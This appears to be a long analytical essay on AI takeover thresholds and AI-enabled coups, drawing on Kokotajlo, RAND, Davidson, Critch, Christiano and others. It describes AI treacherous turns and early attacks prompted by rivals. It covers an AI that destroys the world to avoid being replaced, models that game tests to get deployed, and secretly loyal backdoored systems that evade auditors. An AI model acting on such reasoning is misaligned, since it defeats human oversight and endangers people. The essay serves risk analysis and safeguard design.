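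Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories, but did not explain what in them changed his mind. His best evidence is a third conqueror, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without plague or civil war to help him. But Afonso wanted harbors, not whole empires, so his success does not show that Cortés or Pizarro could have conquered theirs without smallpox.

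This objection is less reassuring for AI, which could benefit from disease as the Spanish did. Smallpox helped the Spanish because it mostly spared them, and no human disease can infect a computer. If the RAND team is right about engineered pathogens, an AI could also use them to cause the chaos itself.

The historian Matthew Restall disputes the idea that a few Spaniards conquered Mexico. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he argues that native allies so outnumbered the conquistadors that the conquest was in many respects a civil war. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Their allies had their own aims, but the Spaniards ended up in control and later broke their treaties with them. Restall's point does not make an AI takeover less likely, but it suggests that most of the attacking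 force could be human.

The analogy is also weaker because developers have kinds of control over an AI that the Aztecs did not have over Cortés. Developers build the AI and can study it beforehand, restrict what it knows and cut off its power supply, at least while it runs on their machines.

People may also release an AI on purpose. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists possible reasons: competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, moral conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, or desperation, for instance if they are close to death. An AI could also be in charge while still formally confined. If its advice to a company had never been wrong, employees might follow it rather than risk their jobs by ignoring it.

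Governments could be slow to recognize an attack. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments have no common framework for analyzing such incidents and no agreed list of warning signs. In *Infinite Potential*, another RAND project (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), four groups playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which included working out what the attack meant for national security.

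Even if people then united, they might have no good way to strike back. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the entire internet, and deploying specialized AI against it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable, and each could do enormous collateral damage. An AI that people could easily have stopped in its first week might therefore be prepotent by the time they agree to stop it.

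An AI could begin a takeover long before it had a decisive strategic advantage, and acquire one only near the end. Cortés similarly had no decisive advantage when he landed in Mexico. His enemies could have destroyed his force, and in 1520 they nearly did. He gained the strength to win during the war, mainly from allies.

### Attempts that fail

An AI that attacked too soon might lose and still kill millions of people. Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, *major strategic advantage*, which is enough power "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more.

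An AI could reach this threshold with only one or two of what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How skilled it would have to be at them depends on the world's defenses. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal.

Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. A patient AI with no competitors has good reason to wait until then, but Sotala argues that an AI with rivals may have reason to attack before it can expect to win.

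Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over now. If it waits a year, its chance will rise to 60 percent, but only if no other AI acts first, and it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that one will. Waiting therefore gives it a 6 percent chance of success, so it attacks now, although it will probably fail. Several AI systems that reason this way could do terrible damage one after another before people contained them. An AI might also rebel just to gain enough independence to defend itself against stronger systems, without intending to rule the world.

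An AI might launch an attack that isn't meant to leave it in power, and it wouldn't need to dominate anyone or survive to do so. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines an AI that wants to minimize the amount of something in the world and expects people to replace it with a system that doesn't share this aim. Blowing up the world might be its best option. Another AI might threaten destruction as blackmail and have to carry out the threat.

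A failed attack could also make a later one more dangerous. Sotala expects a catastrophe to strain institutions and make cooperation and long-term planning harder, just when people most need to control the next AI project.

### The point of no return

People may lose the chance to prevent a takeover years before it happens. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when those working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He gives three examples:

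- A laboratory has a superhuman AI that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak, specialized AI systems are making so much money that it has become politically impossible to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power.
- AI persuasion tools have left the public so divided that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously.

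In the second and third examples, no AI has crossed either threshold. Nobody could dominate the world, and a united humanity could still switch off all the AIs. But it won't, because too few people want to, and those who do no longer have the means to persuade the others.

In *Against GDP as a metric*, Kokotajlo argues that to pass this point an AI would only have to neutralize its opposition, because time would then be on its side. It could do this without an army. It might persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked, which would be easier if respected people already thought so. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction, even though AI that expensive would be of little use to most businesses. He therefore does not expect rapid economic growth to be a reliable warning. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated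 the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

In 2020, Kokotajlo described the opposition as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". Silencing the opposition would be harder now that Axios explains the probability of doom to general readers, though wide awareness doesn't guarantee that anyone will act.

The idea is useful for deciding when to act, but it is a poor measure of an AI's power. It describes the political position of one group of people, which can recover in ways nobody foresaw. Influence may also fade over many years, with no clear date when it is lost. Kokotajlo accepts this and allows that the loss may already have begun.

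### Rivals and human hands

An AI that could outmatch every human opponent might still lose to other AI systems. But such rivals may not protect people. Kokotajlo argues that misaligned systems would share an interest in silencing human safety advocates, whatever their other quarrels, and he points out that European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves in the middle of conquering Peru. (Systems that take over together, with no single winner, raise separate problems.)

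AI also depends on physical things that people now provide. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the factories that make its chips need materials and equipment from many countries. This dependence appears in the RAND team's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction. As Vermeer sets it out in Scientific American, the AI would have to:

1. adopt extinction as an objective
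2. gain control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed
4. carry on without humans to support it, because it would still have to find and kill the survivors after society began to collapse

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

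If an AI killed everyone before it met the last requirement, power stations would run short of fuel or break down, probably within weeks. Even if the electricity stayed on, the AI's hardware would wear out. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would shrink to about 105 million in ten years and 36 million in twenty. An AI that cared about its own future would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until robots could replace them.

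An AI's need for human labor gives people some protection against early extinction, but much less against takeover. Rulers have always depended on the labor of those they rule. An AI could dominate the world while humans ran its power stations, as long as it could pay, threaten or deceive enough of them. Many might not know they were working for an AI, especially if humans officially owned its headquarters.

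Dependence on human labor matters more for prepotence than for decisive strategic advantage. If all humans agreed to stop an AI that needed their labor, they could refuse to repair its power lines or make its chips. The AI would be prepotent only if it could outlast the strike or finish changing the Earth before its machines failed. In practice, such a strike would be very hard to organize, and it might cut off the strikers' own food and electricity.

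Robots could remove this safeguard. In a paper on robotics policy, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A robot that can carry boxes cannot necessarily maintain a chip factory, so an AI might gain a useful army well before it had an economy that could run without people. During that time, it might be able to take over but not to survive alone.

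### Which threshold is necessary, and which is enough?

To take over, a single misaligned AI needs a decisive strategic advantage over the opposition it actually meets, including any that forms once people see what is happening. It can start without this advantage but must have it by the end of the takeover. The advantage is enough if the AI chooses to use it and the people it still depends on keep working.

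| Threshold | Necessary for takeover by one AI? | Sufficient, if the AI wants to rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to defeat a united humanity and all rival AI | No, because people may stay divided | Yes |
| Decisive strategic advantage over actual opposition | Yes, by the end | Yes |
| Prepotence | No, because a united humanity may never form | No, because the AI may be unstoppable without being able to rule |
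| Major strategic advantage | Usually reached on the way | No |

Prepotence is neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover, but it is dangerous in a different way. Self-copying machines might destroy the conditions for human life without making any decisions about human affairs. If the Human Fragility Argument is roughly right, a prepotent AI that nobody had made safe could be deadlier than an AI that took over but still needed human workers.

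Major strategic advantage is the cautious threshold. An AI that reaches it may never be able to rule the world, so expecting every such AI to take over would produce many false alarms about takeover. The alarms would still be valid warnings of mass death, because an AI that is unlikely to succeed could kill ten million people trying to take over.

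## Which threshold matters when people use AI to seize power?

Someone who uses AI to seize a country only has to overcome the people there who resist, which takes far less than a decisive strategic advantage over the world. The AI doesn't need to be prepotent either, because it works for the person who controls it. A government that watched only for these two thresholds could miss an AI-enabled coup. But a coup in the country that leads in AI could bring its new ruler much closer to dominating the rest of the world.

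### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. It focuses on AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers.

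Today, plotters must win other people over, or at least persuade them not to resist. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* to explain how they do it. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis most try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. They may also call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most other soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know how many of their comrades agree with them.

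A new regime also needs cooperation after it takes power. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. A regime that could replace unwilling officials and workers with AI would have less reason to give up power.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could free a plotter from needing other people:

- *Singular loyalty.* AI systems might openly obey one leader. A president could point out that drones have always followed orders and that he is the commander in chief. To refuse an illegal order, a military AI would have to judge what was legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis, and officers may not trust it to do so.
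- *Secret loyalty.* An AI might seem to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a spy. A chief executive could tell a company's AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the one after that. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but these are still fairly easy to detect.
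- *Exclusive access.* A few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves. If AI matched the efficiency of the human brain by 2030, the largest company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Many employees can use their company's best models today, but executives might be the only people left with access once AI had replaced the researchers.

### Project Prometheus

One of the report's fictional scenarios combines all three:

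1. In 2030, the US government merges the country's frontier AI development into a single project, Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad authority.
2. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
3. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
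4. His AI workforce hides a backdoor in the new systems, and each generation passes it on to the next. Outside testers can't find it, because nobody else has AI as good as his.
5. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that contain the backdoor.
6. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

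Reeves doesn't set out to become a dictator. The second decision does the most to make the coup possible, because it removes the people who would have had to write the backdoor and could have refused or reported it. At the time, it would look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

The fifth step is the least certain. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a real military would probably use hundreds of specialized AI systems, so the backdoor would have to survive in many different designs. Military reviewers already look for foreign sabotage and might find the backdoor. But Reeves wouldn't need every machine. Davidson thinks 10 percent could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

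A plotter might not need a backdoor. In another of the report's scenarios, a company builds factories and general-purpose robots, then uses them to make an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break up the company. In a third, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and make it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. The adviser would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio station, but more convincingly, because each soldier would hear the news from a source he trusted.

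### A coup measured against both thresholds

In a hypothetical world with 100 units of power, one country has 10, and a side needs twice its opponents' power to win. A plotter with 1 unit can take the country if people with 0.4 units resist and everyone else waits to see who wins, because the plotter needs only 0.8. To dominate the rest of the world, which has 90 units, the new ruler would need 180, but the whole country has only 10.

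The relevant threshold is therefore a decisive advantage over the actual opposition in one country. Davidson and colleagues propose a rule that fits this threshold: no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It is hard to know how much is enough, because that depends on who everyone else expects to win.

A test for prepotence would pass the robots that make Reeves a dictator, because he could still switch them off.

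Davidson and colleagues recommend giving autonomous weapons an off switch that people can operate remotely and that does not rely on the AI's judgment. The switch would prevent a coup only if someone other than the plotter could use it. In the interview, Davidson suggests letting one company's AI run a military robot while another company's AI can shut the robot down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems.

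In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises the same problem of too few "fingers on the button". He worries that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also describes a world divided among several autocratic powers, each with its own advanced AI. None could conquer the others, so none would have a decisive strategic advantage. But each could use AI to watch and suppress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to resist with. Most of humanity could lose its freedom this way without anyone crossing either threshold.

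### From a firm to a state to the world

The head of an AI company who wanted to rule the world might proceed in three steps, while a president could skip the first.

| Step | What it takes | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a firm | Sole command of its strongest AI | The board, employees, usage logs and code review |
| Control of a state | More force than opponents use, and a general belief that resistance is hopeless | Courts, the legislature, soldiers and rival AI companies |
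| Decisive strategic advantage over the world | An overwhelming economic or military lead | The spread of technology, coalitions, embargoes and attacks by other states |

Amodei ranks AI companies last among four groups he worries about. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI and then undemocratic countries with large data centers. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies, since he runs one. These companies have the models, the expertise and influence over a huge number of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

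A company also has more to hide than a president does. Davidson points out that if a company trained a secretly loyal model, someone might test a stored copy five years later with a better method and expose the plot. A president can ask for loyal military AI in public and call it the normal chain of command. However, the company already has the strongest AI, which a president would have to get from it.

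Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 percent, a number he calls "very made up". He supposes that a coup would require two unlikely things, such as an executive's willingness to do something outrageous and the technical success of the plan. He gives each a probability of about 40 percent, which makes 16 percent for both. He then wonders whether the figure should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government.

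*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, follows a chief executive who becomes the effective dictator of the world. It assumes that the executive is hungry for power and seizes the chance when it comes. A skeptic in the discussion of the scenario doubted that an AI could help much by slightly biasing its advice in the executive's favor. The skeptic thought this would multiply the odds of success by ten at most, which would raise a chance of one in 10,000 to only about one in 1,000. After other readers pointed out that the AI in *AI 2027* is far better than humans at politics, the skeptic withdrew the objection for an AI that strong but kept it for weaker ones.

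The last step, from controlling one country to controlling the world, need not involve war. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. If AI and robots do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output, so a bigger economy may grow faster.

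Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, starting at 6 percent and 4 percent a year. After 10 years they reach 150 and 67. After 15 years they reach 600 and 100, and after 16 they reach 1,500 and 111, so the larger one produces 93 percent of the total. Less than a year later, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe only the early part of such growth. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth dramatically.

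The leader would need to start with more than half of world output, because everyone else could trade together and grow as a single bloc. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar gain would take the American share to around 70 percent. The leader would also temporarily lose output if it cut off trade, since no country makes everything it needs.

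Davidson thinks the spread of technology is the strongest objection. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Their AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, so Germany would have the robots too. A dictator could forbid such sales, which is one reason a coup would make world domination more likely. Davidson also expects a democratic United States to restrain itself, because many powerful Americans value trade and democracy and would not want to dominate a country like Britain.

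A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* questioned how much technology would leak. If AI systems did all the research, no human would know the secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But foreigners could still reverse-engineer the resulting products, and a small nation would struggle to deter an attack.

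A company might try to seize power without first controlling the government. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on frontier AI that acquires $1 trillion worth of factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion in productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year at first, but later found faster growth more plausible if the AI had already greatly improved its own software. The government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the ninth month, so the company would probably have to capture or paralyze it anyway.

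### Would the new ruler stay in control?

A coup can succeed even if the AI behind it is misaligned. If a president gave his AI an army because he wrongly believed it was loyal, Davidson says, he would be laying the groundwork for an AI takeover. He might rule for a while before the AI removed him.

Some replies to the report argued that if someone used AI to seize power, an AI takeover would become much easier. Most people would oppose the plotter, so he would have few people to help him supervise the AI. He would also have to put it in charge of weapons and government offices, which would help a misaligned AI take over. Any safeguard that let other people interrupt the AI would also let them interrupt the coup, so he would have a reason to remove it.

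If the AI won power and then obeyed the new ruler, that would be some evidence that it was aligned. The evidence would be weak at first, because a misaligned AI might keep a human in office while it gained strength, as Cortés did with the Aztec emperor.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, hoped that this danger would discourage company executives. An executive who was 95 percent sure that an AI was loyal would still be taking a one in 20 chance of handing it the world, and would be giving up a comfortable life if the gamble failed. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have much better tests than outside auditors and could train the AI to pass the auditors' tests without teaching it to pass the company's own. But he accepted that a plotter would need to spread the AI through the military quickly, and that anyone seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do so. Fear of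 misalignment would therefore do least to deter reckless executives, who most need restraining.

One can also argue that a human dictator would be better than an AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy only a tenth of it. If the chance of an AI takeover were above 10 percent, a human takeover that was certain to prevent it would be the lesser evil. This argument fails if a human takeover makes an AI takeover more likely, which it might, given how a plotter would have to use AI. It also depends on the assumed figure of a tenth.

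Prepotence becomes important once the ruler can no longer stop the AI. This could happen without any misalignment, because the AI could still be doing exactly what the ruler wanted. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders might use AI to preserve their goals far into the future. An AI that kept enforcing a dead dictator's wishes would be prepotent if no living person could switch it off and it transformed the Earth on a large enough scale.

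### Can a decisive strategic advantage be legitimate?

Amodei wants the United States and its democratic allies to achieve "predominance in powerful AI" so that they can defend themselves, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also fears that if an authoritarian state took the lead in AI, recursive self-improvement could make it impossible to catch. He therefore opposes selling chips or chip-making tools to China. Anthropic could benefit from these policies because it competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to American defense and intelligence agencies.

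He does not want democracies to have unlimited power either. He thinks they should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses, so he would allow them with strict oversight, possibly by branches of government other than the executive.

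Forethought's essay describes a peaceful route for supporters. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so they could in principle outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on chip exports. The other countries might not see this as peaceful.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what a US government project should do if it gained a decisive advantage. Any plan for using the advantage would have to be nonviolent, leave adversaries their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a plan may be impossible, in which case the project should prioritize diplomacy. Amodei's proposal illustrates the difficulty, because a coalition that limits what autocracies do to their own citizens overrides part of their sovereignty, even if it does so for good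 reasons.

Elections would not settle whether the alliance is legitimate. Voters in the allied countries could remove their own leaders, but billions of people elsewhere would have no say over an alliance that could dominate them. An international project open to every country would have a better claim to represent humanity, though its members would presumably include governments that don't represent their own citizens.

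An alliance might also shrink. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, or AI might help its members make binding commitments. Both answers assume the members' values will stay the same after they become far more powerful.

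The same danger exists within a single project. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that merging a country's AI projects could reduce racing and make its models harder to steal. But perhaps nobody outside the merged project could check its AI for secret loyalties, and the military would depend on one supplier. They would avoid a merger unless it were necessary to reduce other risks, and would want courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments to oversee any merged project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of new models. Davidson thinks that a carefully designed single project could be safer than today's lightly regulated companies, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

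Training AI to obey the law would help, but it would protect bad laws as well as good ones. Filan points out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agrees that a fully automated army would need some built-in answer about whom to support if part of a country tried to break away, a question people have so far been able to leave open until a crisis came.

Allies could also share control. Davidson and colleagues cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against other countries without each other's consent. A country that holds all the weapons might break such a promise, so they also suggest supporting AI development and chip production in several countries. An alliance might then have a decisive strategic advantage that no member could use alone. But if all the members bought their AI from one company,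 and that AI was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the chief executive could gain control of the whole alliance.

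## Which threshold matters when many AI systems share power?

Prepotence is the more useful threshold in a world with many powerful AI systems. Rivals may keep any one system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, yet people may be unable to stop what the systems do together, as with the ten uncontrolled systems. Several researchers have described how humans could lose control of such a world without any AI seizing power. But the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argue that humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with one.

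### How one powerful system becomes many

Critch and Krueger expect powerful systems to multiply, a view they call the *multiplicity thesis*. Besides the pressures from buyers, outsiders and imitators, they think conflict among a system's makers may lead to more systems. A team that was never sure it would succeed may not have agreed in advance on how to use what it built.

Critch and Krueger are unsure whether people would manage the result well when many AI systems share power. The Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But automated trading programs run by competing firms helped cause the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, and generals in the First World War had not worked out how to fight with their weapons. Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity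 suddenly becomes able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. The Montreal Protocol is encouraging only if AI leaves people a similar amount of time to respond.

### An economy that doesn't need people

Critch and Krueger describe one way many AI systems could together become prepotent. Companies gradually replace their workers with AI. Idealists set up fully autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations take up mining, drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials.

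Mass unemployment would be bleak, but they don't consider it a threat to human survival by itself. The threat comes when some combination of corporations can sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans. People then have nothing the corporations need and lose the bargaining power that comes from trade. No single developer is responsible for the economy as a whole, so perhaps nobody has tried to make it safe. Its waste and resource use would endanger people unless the leading corporations agreed to look after humans who produced nothing for them.

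People's bargaining power depends less on how much work they do than on whether machines could take it over. A strike would stop the economy if people did only 5 percent of the work but nothing could run without it, whereas it would achieve little if they did 40 percent and machines could replace them within a week. Employment figures could therefore overstate or understate people's bargaining power.

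Even after losing this bargaining power, people might still own the corporations, make the laws and control the police, and if they all agreed, they could cut off the electricity. The machine economy becomes prepotent only when it can also withstand such a shutoff.

### The production web

Critch imagines in more detail how such an economy might form in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021):

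1. Software firms sell AI "management assistants", and managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that are slow to automate their decisions fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt the software.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
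4. Software and robots replace most of the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become plentiful and cheap.
5. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. It is hard to prove harm in court while consumers are doing so well.
6. People finally agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The machines slowly use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

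The web is prepotent by the sixth step, because people can no longer stop it even though they all want to. But they may lose practical control earlier. In another version of the story, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The web may not yet be prepotent at that point, because a united humanity would not have to fight that war, but humanity as divided as it actually is has already lost control of it.

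In Critch's variations on the story, engineers may lose their jobs before managers do, and banks may automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls the underlying competition to produce more a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off will catch up. Correcting or closing one company would not stop the production web, because another would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as give individual AI systems better goals.

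In a faster version, which he calls a flash economy, automated organizations learn within months to bargain with human companies. The organizations win people over with free houses, cars and yachts. In the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out. If no factory ran out of resources, one would become about 60 million in ten days, which would leave very little time to organize a response.

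The story doesn't fully explain why companies would stop serving their owners. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders could tell it to spend some of the profits on protecting air, water and food. A company that did this might fall behind its competitors, but how far depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose two companies of equal size earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its profit on human needs. After 50 years, the first is only about 1.6 times as large as the second. If both earned 100 percent a year, the first would be 13 times as large, and might be able to take whatever the second owned.

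A law requiring every company to spend the same tenth would remove the disadvantage. But it would have to apply almost everywhere, because in Critch's story the countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones either relax their rules or lose influence.

### Success on paper

Christiano thinks failure probably won't look like a single AI quickly gaining a decisive advantage. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two other possibilities.

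In the first scenario, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and these goals drift away from what people want. Reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading a voter is easier than helping her work out whom to vote for. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them and they have to automate the corrections too. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence.

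Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone recognizes that something has gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a time, and experts disagree about whether things are getting better. Some states may slow AI down, but those that do fall behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning gradually matters less until people have no real influence over where society is going.

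The second possibility ends more suddenly. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in tests to get deployed, and better tests might only teach it to look more trustworthy. While these systems are weak, they gain influence by being useful. The turning point comes when people could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems go wrong together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might trigger one. The systems would not have to coordinate, since each could recognize on its own that it no longer had a reason to behave.

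It could also happen quietly. Generals might give an order to a largely automated army and find that nothing happens.

In an AXRP interview (2021), Christiano compared the problem to delegating all of the world's work to 100 billion new employees. People could not easily go back, partly because they would have no other way to get the work done and partly because the employees could stop them. Only the power to stop people makes the employees prepotent, but dependence on their work could keep people from trying to go back long before the employees have that power.

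### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Krueger also helped write, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they cannot work without them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the need for human labor and thought has an effect even when nobody is trying to steer:

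- **The economy.** Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Labor has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy.
- **The state.** Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its people.
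- **Culture.** A belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread beliefs among themselves, even a belief that was deadly to humans might survive.

As AI replaces people, these pressures weaken together. People might ask the state to protect their wages, but companies that profit from automation can use that money to influence politicians and public opinion. If they succeed, they become richer and can buy more influence.

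Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the world's resources, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. People are then five times as rich as before, but AI systems control nearly all of the economy. If people's share then falls to half a percent without further growth, they have half of what they started with, and AI systems may also have driven up the price of land and energy.

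Prosperity and rising wages would therefore be poor signs that people were still in control. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on economists' simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every job.

People could lose their influence to AI systems without any single decisive event. The loss becomes effectively irreversible once people can no longer command enough resources, or influence enough institutions, to change course. That could happen before the machines are prepotent, because a population without income or political power might still be able to wreck the data centers if everyone acted together, although it would have lost the ordinary means of organizing.

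### Placing the scenarios

The scenarios differ mainly in their speed, in what drives them and in when it becomes too late.

| Scenario | Speed | What drives it | When people can no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine economy | Gradual | Autonomous firms replace human ones | When the economy can grow without people and withstand their opposition |
| Production web | Years | Competition to produce more | When its facilities are too well defended and people depend on them too much |
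| Flash economy | One to two years | The same competition, with AI that improves within months | As self-copying factories spread in the second year |
| *What failure looks like*, first part | Gradual | AI pursues what people can measure | No clear date |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | A slow build-up and a sudden end | Training favors systems that seek influence | When people could not recover from many systems failing at once |
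| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual | Institutions stop needing people | When people lose the resources and influence to change course, with no single date |

The slow scenarios don't require AI to be as capable at the start as a system that takes over from inside a laboratory, because people hand over much of the power themselves. But people would have to keep doing so for years, so competition would have to be strong enough to outweigh the warning signs. AI that merely maximized production would soon do visible damage, whereas AI that made the world look good by many sensible measures would cause less alarm and could stay in use under weaker competition.

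No AI needs a decisive strategic advantage in any of these scenarios. Prepotence marks the moment when even a united humanity could do nothing. In most of the scenarios that moment comes late, probably well after what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual scenarios implausible because they leave out opposition and conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance, whereas people have often organized against technologies and changed how societies used them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must still decide to go through.

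Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before anyone builds it. He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

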